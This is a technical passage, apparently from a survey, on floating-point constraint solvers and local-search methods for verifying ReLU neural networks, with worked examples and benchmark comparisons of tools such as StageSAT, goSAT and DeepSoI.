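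The circuit multiplies two floating-point numbers by multiplying their significands and adding their exponents. For 24-bit significands, a schoolbook multiplier forms 576 one-bit products and sums them into a 48-bit result. Since a network's weights are constants, a solver can drop the rows of one-bit products for the weight's 0 bits, which are about half of the rows.

Constants help less with addition, because both the product and the running sum depend on the input. With three significant decimal digits, adding 9.98 and 0.0456 takes four steps:

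1. Write the second number as 4.56 × 10^−2 and shift it two places to match the exponent of the first.
2. Add the digits, which gives 10.0256.
3. Move the point so that one digit stands before it, which gives 1.00256 × 10^1.
4. Round to three digits, which gives 1.00 × 10^1, or 10.0.

The circuit has to allow for every possible shift because the exponents aren't known in advance. It must also handle cancellation, as in 1.23 − 1.22 = 0.01, where the first nonzero digit has moved two places and the circuit has to locate it. Brain and colleagues note that cancellation is rare but has a disproportionate effect on the design of adders. Special values add more branches. A value can be normal, subnormal (so close to zero that it has fewer significant digits), zero, infinite, or NaN ("not a number", the result of operations such as 0/0). With five kinds of value for each operand and five rounding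 modes, a single addition has 125 cases.

Brain and colleagues reduced the overhead with SymFPU, a library of encodings that keeps numbers in their split form between operations. With SymFPU, the solver CVC4 solved the most formulas in all but two of their eleven test suites. Neural networks still produce large formulas. The digit classifier from the earlier sections needs 89,400 multiplications and as many additions. If each operation took only 1,000 gates, the formula would have almost 180 million gates, whereas a processor does the same computation in about 180,000 operations.

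### Representing functions and ULP distance

The alternative is to write a representing function R, a function of the assignment that is never negative and equals zero exactly when the assignment satisfies the formula. Solving the formula then means finding a point where R is zero, which any program that minimizes functions can attempt. The solver needs no description of rounding, because the processor rounds whenever it computes R.

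Ben Khadra, Stoffel and Kunz (2017), in *goSAT*, give the construction. Each constraint has a distance d that is zero if the constraint holds. The function multiplies the distances within a clause and adds up the clauses:

R(x) = Σ (over clauses) Π (over the constraints in the clause) d(constraint, x)

A product is zero if any of its factors is zero, so one true constraint is enough to satisfy an "or". A sum of non-negative terms is zero only if every term is zero, so every clause has to hold for the sum to be zero.

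If s ≤ t or s = t is false, d is the distance between s and t. If s < t is false, d is that distance plus 1, because making the two sides equal would not satisfy it. If s ≠ t is false, the two sides are equal and d is 1.

The distance counts floating-point numbers. ULP stands for "unit in the last place", and the ULP distance between two numbers is the number of steps from one to the other along the list of representable values. It is easy to compute, because if one reads the bits of a positive floating-point number as an integer, neighbouring numbers give consecutive integers. In 32-bit arithmetic, some distances are:

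| From | To | Ordinary distance | ULP distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | the next number up | about 0.00000012 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 8,388,608 |
| 1,024 | 2,048 | 1,024 | 8,388,608 |
| 0 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 981,668,463 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1,065,353,216 |

A ReLU gives rise to the clause "a ≤ 0 or a ≤ z". If z = 1 and a is three floating-point steps above 1, the first constraint is 1,065,353,219 steps from holding and the second is 3 steps away, so the clause contributes the product of these distances, 3,196,059,657. Lowering a by three steps reduces the second distance to zero, and the product becomes zero too.

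Rounding can hide an error if a solver uses ordinary distances instead of ULP distances. Suppose that x and y should be equal but differ by 10^−170 in 64-bit arithmetic. The square of the difference, 10^−340, is smaller than any positive 64-bit floating-point number and rounds to 0, so a sum of squared errors would be zero even though the constraint is false. ULP distance avoids this problem because it is at least 1 for any two different numbers.

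ULP distance has its own distortion, because representable numbers are denser near zero. In the small network from the first section, the input (0, 0) gives y = 0, and the distance to y > 1.5 is 1,069,547,521. Increasing y to 0.001 reduces this distance by about 92%, although y is still 1.499 below 1.5.

### XSat and goSAT

Fu and Su introduced the approach in 2016 with XSat, which translates the function R into C, compiles it, and minimizes it by basin hopping. This method jumps randomly from the current point, descends to the nearest local minimum, and either stays there or goes back. Fu and Su report on the project page that XSat agreed with the complete solvers MathSAT and Z3 on 34 competition formulas and was on average more than 700 times faster.

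Other groups had less success with XSat. *Just Fuzz It* (Liew, Cadar and colleagues, 2019) tested a version that Fu and Su had submitted to a 2017 competition. The test used 160 formulas, none of them known to be unsatisfiable. XSat solved 69 and answered "unsat" on 34 satisfiable formulas. It gives this answer when the minimizer stops at a value above zero, which may only mean that the minimizer is stuck. Brain and colleagues could not get XSat to run reliably enough to test it.

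goSAT kept the function and changed the machinery around it. It compiles R directly in memory and offers several minimizers from a standard library. Ben Khadra and colleagues compared them on 214 formulas with a limit of 600 seconds and one run per formula:

| Method | Satisfiable formulas solved | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| MathSAT | 100 | 55.5 seconds |
| CRS2, random search | 91 | 2.6 seconds |
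| Basin hopping, as in XSat | 89 | 4.4 seconds |
| ISRES, evolutionary search | 88 | 2.9 seconds |
| Z3 | 85 | 71.4 seconds |
| MLSL, random restarts | 56 | 5.3 seconds |
| DIRECT, deterministic | 45 | 13.6 seconds |

The times exclude runs that ended in a timeout or an error. CRS2 and DIRECT minimized the same functions with the same budget of 500,000 evaluations, yet CRS2 solved twice as many formulas. The settings also matter. On a standard test function, basin hopping stopped at a local minimum of 6.056 until Ben Khadra and colleagues increased its jump size.

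Brain and colleagues later ran goSAT on the same collection with a one-minute limit and got broadly similar results, but some answers differed between AMD and Intel processors. They expected the right compiler settings to fix this. When a solver runs the arithmetic, its results depend on its own processor and compiler, and may differ from those on the machine where a network will run.

### OL1V3R and JFS

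He, Baranowski and Rakamarić (2019) extended local search to floating-point variables in *Stochastic Local Search for Solving Floating-Point Constraints*. Their program, OL1V3R, began as a reimplementation of BV-SLS, from the previous section. OL1V3R searches over assignments directly instead of passing a function to a numerical minimizer, according to the notes for a later version, *fp-sls*.

Flipping a single bit affects a floating-point number differently than an integer. Flipping the last bit of the significand changes the number to an adjacent floating-point number, while flipping the last bit of the exponent doubles or halves it. A search with such moves can therefore take very small and very large steps without anyone choosing a step size. The drawback for networks, as in the previous section, is that each search step has to compare many moves for each of 784 pixels.

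JFS, the "Just Fuzz-it Solver" of Liew and colleagues, guides its search with a fuzzer instead of a distance. A fuzzer is a program that looks for software bugs by running the software on mutated inputs and keeping those that reach new code. JFS turns the formula into a program with one "if" per constraint. The program stops at the first false constraint, so any input that reaches the last line is a satisfying assignment. JFS starts the fuzzer from 100 inputs made up of special values, such as zero, infinity and NaN, and constants from the formula.

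JFS solved 114 of the 160 floating-point formulas within a 900-second limit, compared with 125 for MathSAT, 110 for CVC4, 102 for Z3 and 91 for goSAT. Trying purely random inputs also solved 91, which means many of these formulas were easy to satisfy. No version of JFS solved more than about one in twenty of 482 formulas without floating-point numbers.

JFS would get little guidance from a robustness query. Its program would check the interval for each pixel and then the negated postcondition. Each newly satisfied interval counts as progress, but the final check only passes or fails, so an input that almost changes the label counts as no more progress than one that doesn't come close. Random inputs would also rarely reach the final check, because a random 32-bit pattern lies between 0.4 and 0.6 about once in 850 tries, and all 784 pixels have to be in range at once. Starting from the interval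 endpoints would help JFS reach the final check but not satisfy it.

### Flat functions and false solutions

Representing functions are often flat or jagged. ULP distance takes only whole values, so its graph looks like a staircase, and a minimizer that tests the slope on a step measures zero. Rounding makes the steps wider. Suppose the formula requires 16,777,216 + x = 16,777,218 in 32-bit arithmetic. For every x from 0 to 1, the sum rounds to 16,777,216, so R is constant. Just above 1, the sum jumps to 16,777,218 and R drops directly to zero.

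*Solving Floating-Point Constraints with Continuous Optimization* (Chen, Cui and colleagues, 2025) describes Grater, a solver that uses smoother functions and follows their gradients. Chen and colleagues report that its median solving time was one-thirtieth of that of cvc5, the successor to CVC4. But a smooth function computed with rounding may never reach zero exactly, so Grater accepts any point where the function is below a small tolerance.

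The tolerance lets in false solutions. Fu returned to the problem with two colleagues a decade after XSat, and Zhang, Fu and Ravindran (2026), in *Scalable Floating-Point Satisfiability via Staged Optimization*, give the example

x > 0 and x ≤ 10^−160.

At x = 0, the first constraint is violated only slightly, so a solver with a tolerance may accept this point. XSat requires the violation to be exactly zero, so it would reject x = 0, but it can still fail if its steps are too coarse to get from 0 to a solution such as 10^−200. For a network, a tolerance of 0.0001 on "y > 1.5" would accept an input with y = 1.49995 as a counterexample, even though that input satisfies the specification. Running the network once on that input would reveal the mistake, but only after the search has stopped.

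*StageSAT*, by Zhang and colleagues, combines the two kinds of function, using a smooth one to get close to a solution and an exact one to finish. *QSF*, by Yang, Chen and colleagues, instead treats the number of violated constraints and the size of the violations as separate objectives.

### The three stages of StageSAT

The first stage uses ordinary distances. It separates the linear equations that must hold on their own from all other constraints. For the others, it squares each violation, multiplies within clauses and adds over clauses, as before. For the equations, it computes how far the assignment is from the nearest point where they all hold. If the equations are Ax = b, this nearest point, the orthogonal projection of x, is

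P(x) = x − Aᵀ(AAᵀ)†(Ax − b),

where † marks the pseudoinverse, a generalization of the matrix inverse that also works when some equations are redundant. The first-stage function is

S1(x) = ‖x − P(x)‖² + the squared violations of the other constraints.

Zhang and colleagues use the equations x = 1 and y = x, whose only solution is (1, 1), to explain why the projection helps. The obvious function is the sum of their squared errors, (x − 1)² + (y − x)². The projection maps every point to (1, 1), so S1 is (x − 1)² + (y − 1)².

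| Point | Distance to (1, 1) | Sum of squared errors | S1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 2) | 1.41 | 1 | 2 |
| (2, 1) | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| (1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Moving from (2, 2) to (2, 1) brings the point closer to the solution and lowers S1 from 2 to 1, but it raises the sum of squared errors from 1 to 2 because it breaks y = x.

The sum of squared errors has no false minimum here, so a search can still reach (1, 1), but more slowly. If it starts from (2, 2) and adjusts one variable at a time, it sets x to 1.5, then y to 1.5, then x to 1.25. Each round halves the remaining error. With S1, the search sets x to 1 and y to 1 and finishes. This is a two-variable version of the chains of equations that slowed down local search over the reals.

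Zhang and colleagues prove a limited guarantee for S1. If two points satisfy all the constraints other than the equations, the one with the lower S1 is closer to the set where the equations hold. They call this property partial because it doesn't cover moves that change whether the other constraints hold. The first stage never reports sat because StageSAT computes the projection with rounding.

The second stage starts from the best point of the first and switches to squared ULP distances on the original formula. In the example,

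S2(x, y) = ULP(x, 1)² + ULP(y, x)².

If the first stage ends with x one step above 1 and y two steps above x, S2 is 1 + 4 = 5. The search continues from there, and StageSAT reports sat if S2 reaches 0.

A numerical minimizer may still stop a few steps short of a solution. In a chain of 20 variables that should all be equal, correcting one of them breaks its equation with the next. The third stage therefore moves each variable by a whole number of steps, up to 100 in either direction, and evaluates the same ULP function at the new point. Two variables have 201² = 40,401 combinations of moves and 784 variables have more than 10^1,805, so this stage samples combinations by basin hopping instead of trying them all.

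### A theorem for sat and none for unsat

By the soundness theorem, if StageSAT reports sat, its assignment satisfies the formula. StageSAT reports sat only when the function in the second or third stage is exactly zero. That function is a sum of non-negative terms, one for each clause, and a clause's term is zero only if at least one of its constraints holds in floating-point arithmetic. The sum can therefore be zero only if every clause holds. StageSAT also checks the assignment again before reporting it.

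When the search ends with a value above zero, StageSAT returns "unsat-guess". According to a companion proposition, the method is incomplete, so for some satisfiable formulas it returns this guess or runs out of time. The minimizer may settle in a local minimum, and the third stage covers only a small neighbourhood of one point.

StageSAT also excludes infinities and NaN from its search, so it can't find a solution that assigns one of these values to a variable, and its "unsat-guess" doesn't rule out such a solution. This seldom matters for an image classifier, whose pixels lie between 0 and 1. It would matter for a formula that has separate variables for neurons and is used to check that the output never overflows, because every counterexample assigns infinity or NaN to the output.

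### Results

Zhang and colleagues tested StageSAT on 443 formulas in five suites, with a limit of 20 minutes. They relied on complete solvers to establish which formulas were satisfiable. StageSAT solved 345 of the 347 satisfiable ones and never reported sat for an unsatisfiable one. The hardest suite has 49 formulas, 26 satisfiable and 23 unsatisfiable:

| Solver | Solved, of 26 satisfiable | Proved, of 23 unsatisfiable | Wrong answers |
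|---|---|---|---|
| StageSAT | 24 | 0 | 0 |
| Bitwuzla | 19 | 20 | 0 |
| cvc5 | 19 | 17 | 0 |
| Grater | 15 | 0 | 1 |
| MathSAT | 12 | 14 | 0 |
| XSat | 12 | 0 | 12 |
| Z3 | 10 | 6 | 0 |
| goSAT | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| JFS | 4 | 0 | 0 |

XSat gave 12 wrong answers, all reporting "unsat" for satisfiable formulas, and StageSAT found solutions to all 12. Grater gave one wrong answer, reporting "sat" for an unsatisfiable formula, and Zhang and colleagues attribute this error to Grater's tolerance.

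StageSAT's advantage depended heavily on the kind of formula. It solved each of the suite's eight satisfiable random formulas, which have five or seven variables, in less than a tenth of a second. Bitwuzla took between 38 and 589 seconds on seven of them and ran out of time on the eighth. But Bitwuzla was faster on four formulas from a program that computes square roots, solving each in about six seconds or less, while StageSAT took between 102 and 582 seconds.

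StageSAT ran out of time on four of the 49 formulas. Two of these are satisfiable, have 531 variables each, and come from programs that compute sines. StageSAT still hadn't solved either after 48 hours, while Bitwuzla solved one in 19 hours and the other in 42. But on a smaller sine formula with 381 variables, StageSAT took about six minutes and Bitwuzla found no solution in 48 hours. Bitwuzla proved the other two formulas unsatisfiable in a hundredth of a second.

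There are several reasons for caution about the comparison. StageSAT runs its starting points in parallel, here on a 14-core processor, and the limit was on elapsed time. Three of the suites total 214 formulas and are probably the collection on which goSAT was tested. Brain and colleagues describe that collection as deliberately designed to show the limits of bit-blasting. Zhang and colleagues also write that StageSAT was about ten times faster on average than XSat, but their table shows a lower average time for XSat in all five suites. XSat's times aren't a good measure of efficiency, because it often stopped early with a wrong answer, but they still don't support the claim.

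To see what each part contributes, Zhang and colleagues removed parts of StageSAT one at a time and reran the hardest suite:

| Version | Sat | Unsat-guess | Timeout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full StageSAT | 24 | 21 | 4 |
| Without the first stage | 13 | 22 | 14 |
| Without the third stage | 22 | 23 | 4 |
| Without the projection | 21 | 24 | 4 |
| First stage with absolute instead of squared errors | 18 | 27 | 4 |
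| Without products within clauses in the later stages | 22 | 21 | 6 |

The first stage matters most, which fits the view that ULP distance is precise but hard to search. The projection accounts for only three formulas, a small difference for a randomized method. Zhang and colleagues did not test removing the second stage because, they said, no case in this suite needs it.

The same table shows why an "unsat-guess" isn't a proof. The full version made 94 guesses over all five suites, and all matched the complete solvers' results. But the version with absolute errors made 27 guesses on a suite with only 23 unsatisfiable formulas, so at least four were wrong, and nothing in its output would have shown which.

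### What this implies for networks

The formulas in the hardest suite come from numerical programs and random generators, so how these methods would perform on a neural network has to be inferred by analysis. NeuroCodeBench, a collection of networks written as program code and described in a later section, would be a more direct test. Performance on a network would depend mainly on whether the neurons keep their own variables in the formula.

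If they do, the projection is of limited use because it treats each layer separately. It moves all the variables in a chain of linear equations together, but each equation connects only the outputs a of one layer to the sums z of the next. Only the ReLU, which isn't a linear equation, connects a neuron's z to its a, so the equations of different layers share no variables.

For example, if y is 2 and every other variable in the small network is 0, as after the first move of the search over the reals, the only false equation is y = a1 − a2. The projection spreads the error evenly and gives y = 4/3, a1 = 2/3 and a2 = −2/3, but z1, z2 and both inputs stay at 0. The search has to rely on the ReLU constraints to carry the correction back to the inputs.

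Small ReLU errors give a weak signal in the first stage. The "or" for a ReLU, a ≤ 0 or a ≤ z, contributes the product of two squared violations. If z is 0 and a is 0.1, the product is 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001, while the same error in an inequality such as a ≥ z would contribute 0.01. The search can therefore reach a low value of S1 with many ReLUs slightly wrong, and in the digit classifier 200 small errors could easily change the label. Writing the ReLU as a = max(0, z) would avoid the product, but the solver would have to support a maximum, which XSat's project page doesn't list among its operations.

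The later stages would then have to make every neuron's value correct to the last bit. The classifier has 410 variables besides its pixels, and changing one pixel can alter the rounding in all 100 first-layer sums. The shortcut mentioned for real arithmetic avoids this work by keeping only the pixels of a near miss and running the network on them.

Substituting the neuron variables away builds this shortcut into the search. Zhang and colleagues decided against substitution in StageSAT because rearranging equations can cause overflow or distort the function. This objection mostly doesn't apply to a neural network, because each equation already gives a neuron's value in terms of earlier ones and needs no rearranging. The solver can compute the values in the same order and with the same rounding as the deployed program.

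When the search varies only the inputs, the number of inputs matters more than the number of neurons. The ACAS Xu networks have five inputs and 300 ReLUs, and evaluating one network once takes about 13,000 multiplications. Five variables is within the range where StageSAT was fastest, although the random formulas it solved in that range have a different structure. The digit classifier has 784 inputs, which is more variables than any formula in the hardest suite has.

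The classifier runs quickly, but StageSAT uses a minimizer that doesn't compute gradients. A processor core doing a billion operations per second can run the classifier about 5,600 times a second, or 6.7 million times in 20 minutes. Estimating the slope by changing one pixel at a time takes 785 runs, so 20 minutes is enough for about 8,500 estimates. A gradient attack gets each slope from a single backward pass, which takes about as long as a few runs.

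Inactive ReLUs still cause plateaus, whether the objective measures ordinary distance or ULPs, because any function of y alone is flat wherever y is flat. StageSAT's many starting points would get around these plateaus on the small network, but in 784 dimensions there is no guarantee that a useful share of those points leads to a counterexample.

Rounding in long sums also creates small plateaus. When a neuron's running sum is around 100, neighbouring 32-bit numbers are about 0.000008 apart, so adding a product smaller than half of this leaves the sum unchanged. The minimizer therefore has to take steps large enough to change the rounded result. In a sum of 784 products, the rounding errors also vary from one point to the next, so very small differences in R are weak evidence of which direction is better.

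Substitution also removes most of what StageSAT adds to an ordinary search. It leaves no equations to project onto, and once the pixels are inside their intervals, S1 measures only how far the output is from violating the specification. For a single rival label, this is the squared gap between the two scores, which a gradient attack can minimize with much better information about the slope. For nine rival labels, the "or" becomes a product of nine squared gaps, so halving any one gap divides the product by four, however large the others are. The search may then spend time on a label whose gap is easy to shrink but can't be closed.

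The ULP stages could still be useful for counterexamples that violate the specification by only a few steps, or that exist only because of rounding. The slope of the real-valued network cannot guide the search in these cases, but a search over neighbouring floating-point inputs tests the exact values the program computes. However, each of the 784 pixels can move 100 steps either way, so the search can test only a tiny fraction of these inputs.

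## Can local search be built around the ReLU structure?

The searches in the previous sections change numerical values, which then determine the ReLU phases. A search can also change the phases directly. Once every ReLU has a fixed phase, the network's output is a linear function of its input, and the inputs that produce those phases form a flat-sided region called a linear region. Finding the best input in a region is a linear program, which means minimizing or maximizing a linear expression under linear constraints. Solvers handle linear programs efficiently and change all the variables together, so a chain of equations no longer obstructs the search.

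The diagonals cut the square into four triangles, which are the small network's linear regions. A linear program over either triangle that touches (1, 1) returns that corner, where y = 2. A network with 200 ReLUs may have far too many regions to try in turn, so the search has to choose among them.

### The sum of infeasibilities

DeepSoI, which Wu and colleagues published in 2022, searches over phases but does not confine itself to one region at a time. It begins with the same relaxation as the big-M form, which adds some points that the network can't produce. If z lies between l and u, where l is negative and u is positive, each ReLU becomes three inequalities:

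a ≥ 0

a ≥ z

a ≤ u·(z − l) / (u − l)

In the plane of z and a, these constraints enclose a triangle whose two lower sides are the true ReLU. If this relaxation has no solution, neither does the original formula, so the answer is unsat.

A solution of the relaxation may lie inside the triangle, where the ReLU is wrong. DeepSoI measures the error of one ReLU as

E = min(a − z, a).

The error is a − z if the ReLU is meant to be active and a if it is meant to be inactive. Neither error can be negative inside the triangle, and the smaller one, E, is zero exactly when a = max(0, z). The sum of infeasibilities (SoI) adds up E over all the ReLUs.

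The relaxation keeps every other constraint exactly, including the neurons' equations, the precondition and the negated postcondition. A point with an SoI of zero therefore satisfies the whole formula, and its input is a true counterexample in real arithmetic. Conversely, every counterexample gives an SoI of zero. Wu and colleagues contrast this with PeregriNN, an earlier verifier whose objective only approximates the ReLU errors, so reaching its minimum does not guarantee a counterexample.

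A linear program can't minimize the SoI directly, because the smaller of two linear expressions is not linear. DeepSoI therefore chooses one of the two errors for each ReLU, which makes the total linear. Wu and colleagues call each set of choices a phase pattern. A network with n ReLUs has 2^n phase patterns, but the search can stop as soon as it finds one whose minimum total error is zero.

Choosing a phase this way changes only the objective, so the linear program's solution may still have the ReLU in the other phase, or between the two, if that lowers the objective. All patterns share the same constraints, so the solver can continue from its last solution when the pattern changes.

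The procedure runs as follows:

1. Solve the relaxation. If it has no solution, answer unsat. If its solution satisfies every ReLU, answer sat.
2. Read a phase for each ReLU from the sign of z in that solution, and minimize the cost of the resulting pattern. Call the minimum c.
3. If c is 0, answer sat.
4. Pick a ReLU at random, swap its error term for the other one, and solve the new linear program. Call the new minimum c′.
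5. Move to the new pattern with probability min(1, exp(−β·(c′ − c))), and return to step 3.
6. After T rejected proposals, stop and answer "unknown".

Step 5 is the Metropolis rule, a standard method for random search that favors low costs. It accepts every proposal that does not raise the cost and sometimes accepts one that does. Wu and colleagues set T to only 2 and β to 10. With this β, the search accepts an increase of 0.1 about 37% of the time and an increase of 0.5 less than 1% of the time.

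### Two linear programs on the small network

Linear programs don't allow strict inequalities, so the query becomes y ≥ 1.6 instead of y > 1.5. Both z1 and z2 lie between −2 and 2, so the sloping side of each triangle is a ≤ z/2 + 1.

Suppose the relaxation returns the false counterexample from the big-M example, the input (0.5, 0.75) with a1 = 1.625, a2 = 0 and y = 1.625. Since z1 is 1.25, the first ReLU has an error of min(0.375, 1.625) = 0.375. The second ReLU has z2 = −0.25 and a2 = 0, so its error is 0, and the SoI is 0.375.

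The signs of z1 and z2 give the pattern "active, inactive", whose cost is (a1 − z1) + a2. The next linear program minimizes this cost, which can reach 0, for example at the input (0.6, 1), where z1 and a1 are both 1.6 and a2 is 0. That input is a counterexample, and the search needed no random steps to find it.

The search must flip a phase if it starts with the wrong pattern. With both ReLUs marked inactive, the search minimizes a1 + a2, which can't fall below 1.6 because a1 − a2 must be at least 1.6. Replacing a2 with a2 − z2 leaves the minimum at 1.6, and the search accepts the change because it is no worse. Replacing a1 with a1 − z1 then lowers the minimum to 0. DeepSoI would not start from this pattern here, because every relaxed solution has z1 ≥ 1.2, but in a large network the relaxed solution can easily have some phases wrong.

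Solving a single linear program proves that y is at most 2, because the bounds that imply this, a1 ≤ 2 and a2 ≥ 0, also hold in the relaxation.

### Where an unsat answer comes from

The relaxation alone can't settle every true claim. Suppose the precondition also limits x2 to at most 0.5, and the claim is that y stays below 1.2. The claim is true, since y can reach only 1, but the relaxation allows y to reach about 1.29. The four patterns for the query y ≥ 1.2 have these minimum costs:

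| ReLU for z1 | ReLU for z2 | Minimum cost |
|---|---|---|
| active | inactive | 0.2 |
| active | active | 0.2 |
| inactive | inactive | 1.2 |
| inactive | active | 1.2 |

No pattern reaches 0, so there is no counterexample. DeepSoI returns "unsat" if it has tried every pattern, but this is realistic only for a handful of ReLUs. Otherwise it stops with "unknown", as any local search would. Wu and colleagues show that the probability of visiting every pattern approaches 1 as the run continues, but they don't guarantee how fast.

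The proof comes from the branch-and-bound search around DeepSoI. When DeepSoI stops without finding a solution, the verifier picks a ReLU and creates two subproblems, forcing the ReLU to be active in one and inactive in the other. These are real constraints this time, so the triangle shrinks to a line. In the example, making the ReLU for z1 active sets a1 = z1 and limits y to at most 1, while making it inactive sets a1 = 0 and limits y to at most 0. Neither subproblem allows y ≥ 1.2, and since they cover all cases, the answer is unsat. The verifier runs DeepSoI again in each subproblem that is still open, and in the worst case it has to split on every ReLU.

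An unsat answer thus relies on showing that each final subproblem is impossible, not on a failed search. The verifier Marabou, which now uses DeepSoI by default in place of the Reluplex procedure, can store this reasoning as a certificate. Wu and colleagues explain in their description of Marabou 2.0 that each leaf of the proof tree holds a set of multipliers that combine the linear equations into one that the variables' bounds rule out. A separate checker confirms every leaf, but certificates work with only some of Marabou's features.

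A failed run of DeepSoI still helps the verifier choose which ReLU to split on. The verifier keeps a running average of how much flipping each ReLU changes the cost, called the ReLU's pseudo-impact, and splits on the ReLU with the highest value. In the example, flipping the ReLU for z1 changes the cost by 1 and flipping the other doesn't change it, so the verifier would split on the ReLU for z1. Splitting on the other would leave the point (0.5, 0.5) with a relaxed y of 1.29 until the bounds on z1 tightened. Near the top of the tree, where the averages are based on few flips, the verifier uses a fixed rule instead.

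### What DeepSoI added to a complete verifier

Wu and colleagues tested DeepSoI on 990 queries over 11 networks, each with 512 to 5,196 ReLUs. The networks classify handwritten digits (MNIST), small color photographs (CIFAR-10) and traffic signs (GTSR), or estimate an aircraft's position on a taxiway (TaxiNet). Each program had one processor thread and an hour per query.

With the same starting bounds and splitting rule, the verifier solved 463 queries without DeepSoI and 711 with it. Splitting by pseudo-impact raised the total to 730. One variant replaced the Metropolis rule with a WalkSAT-like rule that always moved to a better neighbor if there was one and otherwise moved at random. It solved eight fewer queries, so the exact form of randomness mattered little.

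| Networks | Queries | Same verifier without DeepSoI | Mixed-integer solver | ERAN | DeepSoI with pseudo-impact |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 270 | 92 | 129 | 128 | 136 |
| TaxiNet | 270 | 127 | 219 | 218 | 248 |
| CIFAR-10 | 270 | 65 | 144 | 149 | 166 |
| GTSR | 180 | 180 | 180 | 168 | 180 |

The gain was largest on one TaxiNet network, where the verifier solved 70 queries instead of 2 when it used DeepSoI with its original splitting rule. The verifier gained nothing on the traffic signs because it already solved every query without DeepSoI. Some of the printed totals differ by one or two from the sums of their rows.

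DeepSoI's lead over other verifiers is smaller. ERAN, which combines bound propagation with the Gurobi solver, solved 663 queries in total and did better than DeepSoI with pseudo-impact on the smallest MNIST network. It was also ahead at time limits under about 30 seconds, probably because DeepSoI spends longer on each subproblem before splitting. PeregriNN solved 121 of the MNIST queries, compared with DeepSoI's 136. Wu and colleagues left out several strong verifiers that run on GPUs, because their own runs on a CPU.

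Two versions of DeepSoI running side by side solved 742 queries, while ERAN with two threads solved 673. Most of the advantage was on satisfiable queries, where a search for counterexamples ought to help. A separate test on 360 queries fits this explanation: raising the rejection limit T from 1 to 6 increased the satisfiable queries solved from 192 to 207, while the unsatisfiable queries solved stayed at about 90.

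A gradient attack might still solve these satisfiable queries in seconds. To check, Wu and colleagues ran AutoAttack, a strong collection of attacks, on 40 images and three MNIST networks, and recorded the smallest change it could find that altered each label. They then used their verifier to search for a counterexample with a 2% smaller change, and repeated this until it proved that none existed or 30 minutes had passed. They found a smaller change in 53.3% of the 120 cases. Among these, the median reduction was 22% and the largest was 58%.

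The test shows that the attack missed counterexamples that the verifier could reach. It does not show that DeepSoI would beat the attack without using the attack's results, because DeepSoI started from the attack's wrong label and radius. It also does not show what the local search can do alone, because the search ran inside the complete verifier throughout. Wu and colleagues list a stand-alone attack based on DeepSoI as future work.

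### Climbing from one linear region to the next

Other methods search over real inputs and use linear programs to take long steps. The earliest here is Sherlock, from *Output Range Analysis for Deep Neural Networks* by Dutta, Jha and colleagues (2017). It finds the largest and smallest outputs over a set of inputs. To find the largest output, it computes the gradient at the current input, works out the linear region around that input, and solves a linear program for the best point in the region. It repeats this until the output stops rising.

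Sherlock then uses a mixed-integer solver to check whether any permitted input produces an output at least δ higher than the best value found so far. The tolerance δ is 0.001 in the experiments. If there is such an input, the climb restarts from it. If not, the true maximum is less than δ above the best value found. Each restart raises the output by at least δ, so the procedure always ends.

On the small network, a climb from (0.2, −0.8) starts with y = −1 and ends with y = 0 on the edge of the flat triangle, where gradient ascent also got stuck. The mixed-integer solver then searches for an input with y ≥ 0.001. Any such input lies in one of the two triangles that touch (1, 1), so the next linear program reaches y = 2. A final solver call finds no input with y ≥ 2.001, which proves that y stays below 2.001 but doesn't rule out values between 2 and 2.001.

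Dutta and colleagues compared Sherlock with Reluplex on 1,400 random networks, allowing 20 minutes for each. Sherlock found the range for 953 and Reluplex for 337. But Reluplex doesn't compute ranges, so the researchers had to call it repeatedly with narrower and narrower intervals, and many of its runs stopped with an error. Neither program solved any network with 250 neurons and half its weights nonzero.

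They also used Sherlock on a digit classifier with 350 hidden neurons. The climbing steps alone found changes that made the classifier label a 0 as an 8 and a 1 as a 2. For an image of a 5, where only a block of 5 × 10 pixels could change, the full method proved robustness. The score for 5 never fell below 9.62, and no other score rose above 5.71.

*Optimizing Objective Functions from Trained ReLU Neural Networks via Sampling* (Perakis and Tsiourvas, 2022) searches over linear regions. Its basic method draws a random input, runs the network once to find the ReLU phases, fixes those phases, and solves the linear program for that region. It repeats this with new random inputs and keeps the best result. On the small network, this succeeds from half of all random inputs, as gradient ascent did.

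Their enhanced version continues from the corner that the linear program returns. Some ReLUs usually have z = 0 there, so several regions meet at that corner. The method frees the phases of only those ReLUs and solves a small mixed-integer program over the neighboring regions. It repeats this until no neighbor is better.

Whether this crosses the flat triangle of the small network depends on which corner of the triangle the linear program returns. It may return any of the three, because every point of the triangle gives y = 0. At (0, 0), both ReLUs have z = 0, and at (−1, 1), only the one for z1 does. Freeing the phases of the ReLUs with z = 0 leads to (1, 1) in both cases. At (−1, −1), only the phase of the ReLU for z2 can be freed. This can't raise y, so the search has to restart from a new random input.

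Perakis and Tsiourvas tested random networks with one or two layers of 100 neurons and gave every method an hour. With one layer, the enhanced method and the mixed-integer solvers reached similar values. With two layers and 1,000 inputs, both the enhanced method (7.50) and basic sampling (6.18) reached higher values than the best mixed-integer method (6.09).

The small mixed-integer programs grow with the network. Relax-and-Walk, the method in *Optimization Over Trained Neural Networks* (Tong, Cai and Serra, 2024), also searches over linear regions but does not use these programs. It solves the linear program for the current region, steps slightly past the best point in the same direction, and continues in the region it has entered. It stops when a region contains no better point. A step that is too long can skip a small region, and one that is too short can fail to leave the current region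 because of rounding.

The method takes its starting points from the relaxed network instead of sampling them uniformly. After the first one, it fixes one ReLU at a time to a different phase and solves the relaxation again to get starts in different regions. This is a good way to avoid getting stuck on plateaus. Even inside the flat triangle, the relaxation allows a1 to rise with z1, and maximizing the relaxed y leads directly to (1, 1). A looser relaxation of a deeper network may give a less useful search direction.

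On random networks with up to three layers of 500 neurons, Relax-and-Walk beat the enhanced sampling method by at least 1% in 64.4% of cases and lost by at least 1% in 12.2%. The test closest to verification used a trained digit classifier with two layers of 500 neurons. For each of 50 images, Tong and colleagues looked for a nearby image that raised the score of a chosen wrong digit as far as possible above that of the correct digit. Relax-and-Walk did better than Gurobi on 68% of the images and worse on 30%. It found counterexamples for five images where Gurobi found none. Tong and colleagues did not compare it with a gradient attack. Neither of these region searches can prove that a counterexample doesn't exist.

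### Choosing which subproblem to open next

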